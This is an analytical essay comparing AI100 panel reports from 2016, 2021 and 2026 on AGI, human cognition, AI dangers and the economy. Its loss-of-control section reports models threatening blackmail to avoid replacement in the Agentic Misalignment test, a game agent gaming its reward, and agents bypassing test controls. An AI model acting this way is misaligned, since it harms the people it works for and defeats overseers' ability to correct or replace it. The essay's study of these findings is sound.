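The argument is stronger if what matters is acting in a world, physical or not. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize organisation, tests whether an AI can learn by acting. The agent enters an unfamiliar simulated environment with no written instructions and has to work out the goal, how things behave and what to do. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. These artificial worlds are simpler and much tidier than a kitchen, but working out unknown rules by experiment is close to what the panel thought machines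 lacked.

The panel's claim was about common sense and general intelligence, though it may well be right about physical skills such as folding clothes. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and a robot can't learn from text about laundry how hard to pull on a sleeve.

Strictly speaking, this expectation is *too vague to judge*, because "perhaps" rules out very little. If we read it as a forecast that AI without a body would make little progress on common sense, it *failed*.

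### What would count as AGI?

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a technical term, but its meaning has shifted.

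Researchers and companies have offered many definitions of AGI, but these measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such work seems to include roofing and nursing, so a purely digital system might never qualify. *Levels of AGI* (Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks. Its "competent" level requires AI to do at least as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of mental tasks.

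François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) against measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that plays perfect chess after a billion games may be less intelligent than a child who plays badly after ten games.

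*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with a well-educated adult on ten groups of abilities, such as mathematics, reading and memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is roughly the continual learning the 2021 panel asked for.

Astra could therefore be very close to AGI under Chollet's definition but far from it under the one in OpenAI's own charter. People may agree completely about what the model can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

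A model's score on one test can depend heavily on the set-up. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is probably closer to what a customer with the right software would get.

Uneven abilities make any overall score harder to interpret. Stanford HAI uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something about an applicant from an exam in an unrelated subject. An AI model's success at Olympiad mathematics doesn't show that it can read a clock, so people have to test even simple abilities separately.

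### Did researchers expect scaling to lead to AGI?

Before models like Astra appeared, many researchers doubted that the usual methods would lead to AGI. AAAI (2025) surveyed the field for a report on the future of AI research. Horvitz, who once led the association, sat on the report's panel with Stone, Kitano and Wooldridge, so the report came partly from people connected to AI100. The survey drew 475 responses, about two-thirds from people at universities and just over half from North America. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. When asked about priorities, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

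The survey shows what respondents thought, but it is weak evidence about the future. University researchers, who could not afford the largest training runs, may have judged scaling differently from people at the companies that did them. The report also came out six months after the first reasoning model, so many respondents had little experience of what such models could do. A respondent who took "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone could also answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI from the mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools that developers use now.

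The answer to SQ5 has *changed in degree*. The 2021 panel saw only early steps towards powerful general-purpose tools. In a statement quoted by Constantin, Wooldridge said that such tools had become "an everyday reality" since 2021. Neither AGI nor human intelligence appears in the twelve takeaways Smith lists, which suggests that the 2026 panel did not consider a declaration about AGI one of its main messages.

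### What has AI taught us about human minds?

The 2021 panel's answer in AI100's *SQ4. How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries* was mostly about people. It stressed that intelligence belongs to groups as well as individuals. How well members take turns and read each other's feelings predicts a group's performance better than their IQs do. Individuals also know less than they think. Most people believe they understand how a toilet works until somebody asks them to explain it, because they rely on knowledge in other people's heads.

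The panel also described growing support for the idea that efficient brain organisation matters more to intelligence than raw speed, along with a more radical theory that intelligence depends on flexible connections across the whole brain. It thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had been a "goldmine" of ideas for studying how the brain learns.

One of those ideas is the prediction error:

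δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

*V* is the future reward the program expects in a given situation, *r* is the reward it has just received, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, *δ* is positive and the program raises its estimate for the previous situation, and if they turn out worse, it lowers the estimate.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains behave much like *δ*. The cells fired when a monkey got an unexpected drink of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, they almost stopped firing at the moment it was due.

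This is an excellent example of AI helping to explain the brain, but it is from the 1990s. The 2026 panel's doubt is about what more recent progress has taught us, and there is good reason to share that doubt. Language models learn language very differently from children. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while GPT-3's training text was several thousand times as long. A model's success with that much text is weak evidence about how a child learns language from so much less.

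Physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" has encouraged many researchers to study intelligence by trying to build it. In *What would it mean to understand intelligence?*, a talk at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), the speaker quoted the remark and concluded that if engineers could not yet build intelligence, some understanding must be missing. The speaker, who had led a department of brain and cognitive sciences for nearly a decade, added that the field did not yet understand intelligence very well. But Feynman did not say that creating something is enough to understand it, and developers who have now built systems that write and reason still cannot fully explain how those systems do it, let alone how people do.

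Cognitive scientists reply that a model can be useful for studying the mind even if it works differently from the mind. The 2021 panel had already called deep learning one of the field's central tools. It also described a heated debate over whether accurate predictions that nobody can explain are better than less accurate ones with a clear logic. The panel expected future AI100 reports to return to this debate.

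Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, sought both accurate predictions and an understandable theory. They further trained one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' own models did. The researchers then improved a simple theory by examining choices that it got wrong and Centaur predicted correctly. People could understand the improved theory, and it predicted about as well as Centaur.

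Critics including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that Centaur does not work like a mind at all. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less if psychologists use Centaur to find where their own theories fail.

The answer to SQ4 has *changed in degree*. The 2021 panel also thought that much about human intelligence remained mysterious, including how people combine information from their senses, their tools and each other. But it saw "remarkable parallels" between deep learning and individual minds, and was more hopeful that AI would help explain those minds. A language model may be more like a community's shared knowledge, the panel's other theme, than like one person's mind, because it learns from the writing of millions of people.

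## How did the list of dangers change?

In 2021 the panel worried mainly about people relying on AI that was not good enough for the job. Courts, employers and hospitals were using software that repeated old prejudices, and many people took its output as neutral. The 2026 panel still has these worries, but most of the dangers in its takeaways come from AI that works well. Such AI can find security flaws, help choose military targets and produce convincing videos of events that never happened.

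The table shows how prominent each danger was in the three reports. The 2026 ratings come from the takeaways Smith lists, so "absent" in that column means only that the panel did not make the danger a main takeaway.

| Danger | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-solutionism (treating AI as a cure-all) | Absent | Central | Absent |
| Biased decisions taken as neutral | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned in general terms |
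| Too much or too little trust in AI | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
| Disinformation and fake recordings | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Absent | Central |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Mentioned, with a case study under SQ7 | Central |
| Loss of control | Mentioned, but dismissed | Mentioned | Central |

### The 2016 panel on threats to humankind

The 2016 panel called the frightening AI of films and novels fictional, and wrote that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future.

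This correctly described 2016, but "imminent" refers only to timing. Two articles in MIT Technology Review that autumn show why the dispute was about more than that. For *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked leading members of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never come.

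Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of AI* (2016), pointing out that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They thought the risk came from giving a goal to a system more intelligent than the people who wrote the goal, who might not be able to undo the results. A danger 30 years away can still justify starting work now if the work might take 30 years.

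### Techno-solutionism

The first danger the 2021 panel listed was *techno-solutionism*, the view that AI is a cure for everything. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) warns that technology often creates larger problems while solving smaller ones. For example, software that speeds up decisions about social services can be so rigid that migrants and others who do not fit its categories lose access.

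The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Toby Walsh, a member of the panel, gave another example in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021). Two Australian states were going to let police use facial recognition to check that people in COVID-19 quarantine were at home. Walsh complained that this had happened "without any debate" despite the known risk of bias against people of colour. Even software that worked perfectly could only have shown police whether somebody was at home. Delivering groceries or replacing lost wages might have done more to keep people there.

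The 2016 report did not discuss this danger, and its design made the panel somewhat prone to it. For each area of city life, the panel asked what AI could do, but rarely whether the city might do better to spend its money on something else.

### Biased decisions that look neutral

Like predictive policing software, a recruiting tool can learn past prejudices from its training data. In 2018 Amazon scrapped one that was systematically biased against women. An audit of another company's CV-screening tool found that it associated good job performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

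Neither is a good reason to hire anyone, but both are more common in some social groups than in others, so a program can favour a group without direct information about who belongs to it. Researchers call this kind of stand-in a *proxy*.

The 2021 panel's best example of a proxy came from healthcare. Hospitals used a program from the company Optum to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The designers left race out and had the program predict each patient's future healthcare costs, which seemed a reasonable measure of illness. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same medical needs, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

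Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs fairly well, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, so a more powerful AI would have predicted costs more precisely and still made the same mistake.

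The panel also worried about courts treating probabilities as facts. Suppose a program correctly gives each of 100 defendants a 60% chance of committing another crime. Forty of them will not, but a judge who sees only "high risk" may treat all 100 as future criminals. A program can report how uncertain it is, but AI100 notes that there is no guarantee people will use this information intelligently.

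The 2016 panel mentioned bias, mostly in policing, and hoped that well-designed software might reduce it. The evidence since 2021 has not been encouraging. For *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on CVs and had three language models match the CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

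### Trusting AI too much or too little

Hospitals often buy software that a company developed using other hospitals' data. Even a difference in how doctors order tests can make its predictions less accurate, and its accuracy may also fall over the years as medical practice changes. The 2021 panel wrote that doctors and managers were poorly equipped to notice these problems, so they alternated between ignoring a system and trusting it even when it was wrong. The panel described this as a central concern of the 2016 report. That description is fair, since the 2016 panel had worried both about drivers who stop watching the road and about doctors who dismiss every warning on their screens.

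An experiment on breast screening shows how strongly a machine's advice can sway people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

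These results suggest that having a human make the final decision, as developers and governments often promise, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially when the human is inexperienced or in a hurry.

### Disinformation and recorded evidence

The 2016 report's section on politics briefly mentions social media bots and automated calls meant to discourage people from voting. The 2021 report gave disinformation its own heading. Its panel feared that fake videos, and bots that make an opinion look popular, would weaken any shared sense of truth, and that arguments about what was real would then turn into disputes over who gets to decide.

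One of the panel's sources, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Ben Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), describes an experiment in which people read five short messages against sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote the messages, and the researchers selected them. The share of people opposed to sanctions doubled, but the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted.

The 2026 panel goes further. According to its takeaway, AI-generated images, audio and video have ended the century-old assumption that recordings are inherently trustworthy.

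Criminals and political operatives have exploited that assumption. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

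People can also use the existence of deepfakes to escape blame for things they really said. In 2023 the family of a driver who had died while using Tesla's Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and could not vouch for the recordings. The judge rejected this argument and ordered Musk to testify, but similar arguments will get harder to dismiss as fakes improve.

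The evidence on politics is less dramatic than the panel's wording. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined a collection of AI-made election material from around the world. Half of it was not meant to deceive, and people could have produced much of the rest cheaply without AI.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians could win back support by dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the tactic worked when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. The experiments predate today's video generators, so people may since have become more willing to doubt what they see. The panel is right that nobody can safely assume a recording is genuine, though many people probably still do.

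### Cyberattack

The 2021 panel's answer on dangers does not mention cyberattacks, which looks like its worst omission. The 2016 panel brought up cybersecurity only as a problem that machine learning was helping to solve.

This danger was fairly easy to foresee. In August 2016, a month before the first report, DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. A system that can find flaws to repair can usually find them for an attacker too. At the final of a later DARPA contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to TechInformed.

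In 2026 AI began to find real security flaws in large numbers. Clubic reports in "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has barely changed.

A 1.4% share of 100,000 flaws is still 1,400 flaws, and if the total doubles while the share stays the same, attackers exploit twice as many. But many of these flaws would have existed whether or not anyone found them, and it is better for a defender to find them first.

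Fixing the flaws may be the bigger problem. "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes", in Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), describes VulnCheck's count of entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers, who have to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else.

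Even a successful repair is risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated.

The 2026 panel's takeaway on cybersecurity covers both people who abuse AI and powerful systems that might do harm themselves. Abuse by people is well established. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

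National security professionals share the panel's concern. In the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, they ranked adversaries' misuse of AI, for instance to create biological or cyber weapons, as the most important threat to US national security. Their job is to think about adversaries, so people in other professions might have ranked a different threat first.

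### Military AI

The 2021 panel wrote in its answer on dangers that AI could make it easier to build machines that "spy and even kill at scale", then discussed what it called subtler dangers. Its case study under SQ7 covered lethal autonomous weapons (AIhub, 2021), which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

The 2026 panel is right that military AI now has a large effect on wars, but exaggerates how new this is when it writes that military AI used to be "a hypothetical point of speculation". The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone footage. In March 2021, UN experts reported that forces in Libya had pursued retreating troops with weapons including the Kargu-2, a drone that can attack without an operator's command. They left it unclear whether the drone had done so.

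Maven has since grown into a targeting system, supplied by Palantir. It helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", in Newsweek (November 2026), describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

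Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other. If somebody gave the system an old record that listed the school as a military building, the software may have worked as intended, and the question would be why nobody checked the record. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time to question each target, even with many teams working at once. If over-reliance did contribute to the strike, the strike involved both one of the oldest dangers in the AI100 reports and one of the newest.

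The 2021 case study was about weapons that act without human approval. Maven keeps a human in charge, at least formally, so international talks about autonomous weapons might not cover systems like it even if they succeed.

### Loss of control

In 2021 the panel gave this danger two sentences. It wrote that losing meaningful control of AI was becoming a greater concern as systems grew more capable and society depended on them more. It then mentioned research on making AI less reliant on explicit goals, which people easily get wrong.

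An AI system can pursue the goal it was given without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would teach it to win races. Instead it learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

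One proposed remedy is to make an AI uncertain about what people want, so it has a reason to let them stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If it acts straight away, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
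- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action only when it is good, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the decision to its owner. If it were certain the action was good, waiting would gain it nothing. The argument assumes the owner can tell a good action from a bad one, which gets harder as the AI's work becomes more complicated. It also assumes the robot cares about what its owner wants, which is a large part of the original problem.

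By 2026, loss of control had become a much more prominent concern. The panel concludes that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and loss of control is the most obvious example.

Some of the evidence comes from artificial tests, such as the one in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), where Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of the runs. The test shows that a model can act against the people it works for without anyone asking it to. It does not show how often an AI would try blackmail in a real office, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement.

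AI agents have also left companies' test environments, and a UN-backed scientific panel has warned that safeguards are "unravelling", according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

The 2016 panel predicted that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. That forecast held up if "near" means about five years. Today's agents can work towards a goal for a long time, but people normally give them the goal. The forecast looks much less reliable for the period up to 2030. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

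### Which dangers should have come first?

Critics like Dafoe and Russell can fairly say that the first two panels played down the long-term risks. Methods for controlling AI may take decades to develop, and a serious loss of control might be impossible to reverse. The panels could have recommended preparing for disaster without believing it was likely. The tone of the reports suited readers who were tired of stories about killer robots, and ActuIA quotes Etzioni praising the 2021 report for avoiding sensationalism, but a report can discuss an unlikely disaster without being sensational.

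Other researchers think present harms, such as patients missing out on care because of a badly chosen proxy, deserved first place in 2021 and still do. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in a 2023 statement, after thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that AI's harms come from what people and companies are already doing with it, and that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from this.

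Narayanan and Kapoor object to the long-term view for another reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, society can handle most of AI's dangers by making institutions more resilient, and drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence could do more harm than good.

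In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the worry about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. Politicians and funders may react differently, because they have to divide limited time and money.

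Present harms have continued. Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, although part of the increase may come from wider AI use and more press coverage.

I think the 2021 panel had good reasons to put bias near the top. Biased software was already affecting decisions about people's health, jobs and freedom, and the evidence was strong. But this does not justify giving loss of control two sentences and cyberattacks none in a report that had to serve for five years. The panel could have covered both in a few more pages without removing anything.

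The answer to SQ10 has changed in degree. The 2026 panel leads its list with dangers that the 2021 panel never denied, and it has not withdrawn the older ones. In the same takeaway as its remark about science fiction, it says that existing ethical concerns "require ever more attention".

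## Has AI changed the economy and work as the reports expected?

AI had no clear effect on the wider economy in 2021, and economists still disagree about whether it does. The 2021 panel called AI's economic significance "comparatively small". The 2026 panel, quoted by Constantin, writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". But between the two reports, companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and researchers found early signs that young people in some occupations were faring worse.

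### What the first two panels expected

The 2016 panel was much more worried about AI's long-term effects on work than its near-term ones. It expected AI to replace tasks before whole jobs, and to do so gradually. In law, for example, software that searched documents had taken over part of first-year lawyers' work, but most legal work still needed a person. Digital technology had mainly displaced middle-skilled workers, such as travel agents, but the panel saw AI starting to move into professional work too. It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation.

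The panel thought that, in the long run, most people's labour might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living. Without new policies, the gains might go to a small group at the top of society. The panel wanted a public debate about sharing the wealth from AI, and mentioned a guaranteed basic income as one possibility.

In its answer to SQ11, the 2021 panel found neither the productivity boom optimists had hoped for nor the mass unemployment pessimists had feared. It also thought AI had played only a very small part in rising inequality, mainly because most of the rise came before companies used much AI. This was a good argument about the past, but it was bound to weaken as more companies adopted AI.

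The 2016 forecast that tasks would change before jobs has *held up* so far. For example, programmers now use AI to write much of their code, but companies still employ programmers. The panel's long-run warning is *too vague to judge*, since it has no date and depends on what governments do.

### How much are companies spending?

The 2026 panel describes capital investment in AI as "unprecedented in scale and speed". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts companies' announced data-centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies can exaggerate in such announcements, though. Stanford HAI lists the plans for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, at between $100 billion and $500 billion, a range so wide that it suggests a goal more than a fixed budget.

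Construction figures are a better guide to what companies are building. According to the trade publisher ConstructConnect, builders started work on US data centres worth $36.9 billion in January and February 2026, compared with $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. A few giant projects can distort a two-month comparison, and January alone accounted for $25.4 billion. The twelve-month average is more reliable, at $9.7 billion a month, or about $116 billion a year.

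Whether the panel is right that this boom has surpassed earlier ones depends on how one measures it. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $500 billion between them that year, much of it on AI. That total equals about 1.6% of US national income. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, estimates in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that railway building took up nearly 7% of British national income in 1847. Even the comparison with the dot-com boom is disputable, because investment was still approaching dot-com levels a month before the panel's report, according to the headline of MacPherson (2026), *Tech Giants Face AI Bubble as Investment Nears Dot-Com Levels*.

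The panel also writes that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025. A rough calculation gives about the same share, since Nvidia's market value rose by about $1.2 trillion that year and the companies in the S&P 500 together gained about $8 trillion.

This spending affects the economy whether or not anyone benefits from using AI. Building a data centre adds to national output, and people whose shares have risen tend to spend more. The 2026 panel says that AI investment is "propping up parts of the U.S. economy", in the takeaway Smith lists, and also that AI's economic impact does not show up in macroeconomic data. These findings are compatible because the second is about the effects of using AI rather than building it. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) warned in February that the economy would be vulnerable if investors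 lost faith, because share prices and investment would fall together.

### Energy and water

In the same takeaway, the panel warns that AI investment is straining energy and freshwater supplies. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 in 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that run email and video streaming.

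AI data centres strain the electricity supply most in the areas where they are built. Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) estimates that the computers in the largest one, Colossus 2, can draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use about as much electricity as 750,000 American homes. Companies can often build a data centre faster than a utility can build the power stations and lines to supply it.

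Data centres also use water to carry away heat, and many of the power stations that supply them need water too. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and about 800 billion more through the electricity they used. Direct use is about a thousandth of what the country's public water systems supply in a year. But a large data centre can take a noticeable share of the water in a small, dry town, which helps explain local votes against new ones. Operators can choose cooling systems that evaporate less water, but these usually need more electricity.

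### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to track employment in each occupation by age group.

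From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. An update in November 2025 raised the figure to 16%. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do the work for them, and did not appear where they mostly used it to learn or improve their own work. According to Quartz, employment of software developers of the same age was nearly 20% below its 2022 peak by September 2025.

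Other causes could also have contributed to the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies began to cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The researchers partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so that equal cuts across a company's staff would not affect the result. They also found the same pattern when they left out computing jobs. But the timing casts doubt on their explanation, because few companies could have reorganised around ChatGPT within months of its release. Something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since made it worse.

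Other studies have found much less. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys ended in 2024, before agents could do much office work.

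In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a study for Yale's Budget Lab, Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole US labour market. They calculated what share of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. In the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and part of that change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed.

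These findings can all be true, because workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are such a small part of the labour force that even a serious fall in their employment would barely change a national average. The disagreement about young workers is harder to resolve. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that studies from Denmark and Australia found little evidence that AI caused any slowdown in entry-level hiring. If AI were already replacing beginners everywhere it can do their work, it should have had a similar effect in those countries.

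That outcome would also be strange, because beginners seem to benefit most from using AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant, which had learned from the best agents' conversations, raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't have it.

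An employer could respond to this by hiring more beginners, since they now become useful sooner, or fewer, since the same number can handle more calls. Much depends on whether customers want more of the service when it gets better or cheaper. A company whose customers call only when something breaks will probably need fewer agents.

AI could also hurt workers without reducing employment. Hale (2026), in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage*, describes research suggesting that AI may be slowing wage growth more than it is taking jobs. That would not fit the Danish results, and Brynjolfsson's team also saw little change in pay. However, employers often adjust wages more slowly than hiring.

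### Who gets the gains?

Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, thinks AI could narrow the gaps between workers and still make society more unequal. In one randomised experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. But automation raises the return on owning assets such as software and data centres, and wealth is much more concentrated than wages. If only a few companies own the best models, other businesses may have to pay them a fee for almost everything they do. Leigh also expects cheap machine expertise to threaten countries such as India and the Philippines, which earn a lot by selling office and support services abroad.

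This is close to what the 2016 panel feared in the long run. For now, most of the gain to capital is in share prices, and shareholders could lose it. But the 2021 panel's reason for dismissing AI as a cause of inequality, that companies hardly used it, no longer applies.

### Three claims about AI's value

People who say AI isn't worthwhile may mean that it has no effect on the economy as a whole, that companies adopting it get no return, or that it doesn't help the people using it. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

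For the economy as a whole, economists look mainly at productivity, or output per hour of work. US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, a summary of the AI Index. One estimate puts AI's contribution at just 0.01 percentage points. Brynjolfsson disagrees, and argued in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains were showing up in national data, according to the AI training company SmarterX. One good year isn't enough to show who is right, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

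The AI Index counts 88% of organisations as AI users, but this includes any that use AI in at least one part of their business. A US Census Bureau survey, which includes the small firms that make up most American businesses, puts the share at only a quarter, according to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Many companies that use AI have seen little benefit. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, about the same share as in its 2025 survey.

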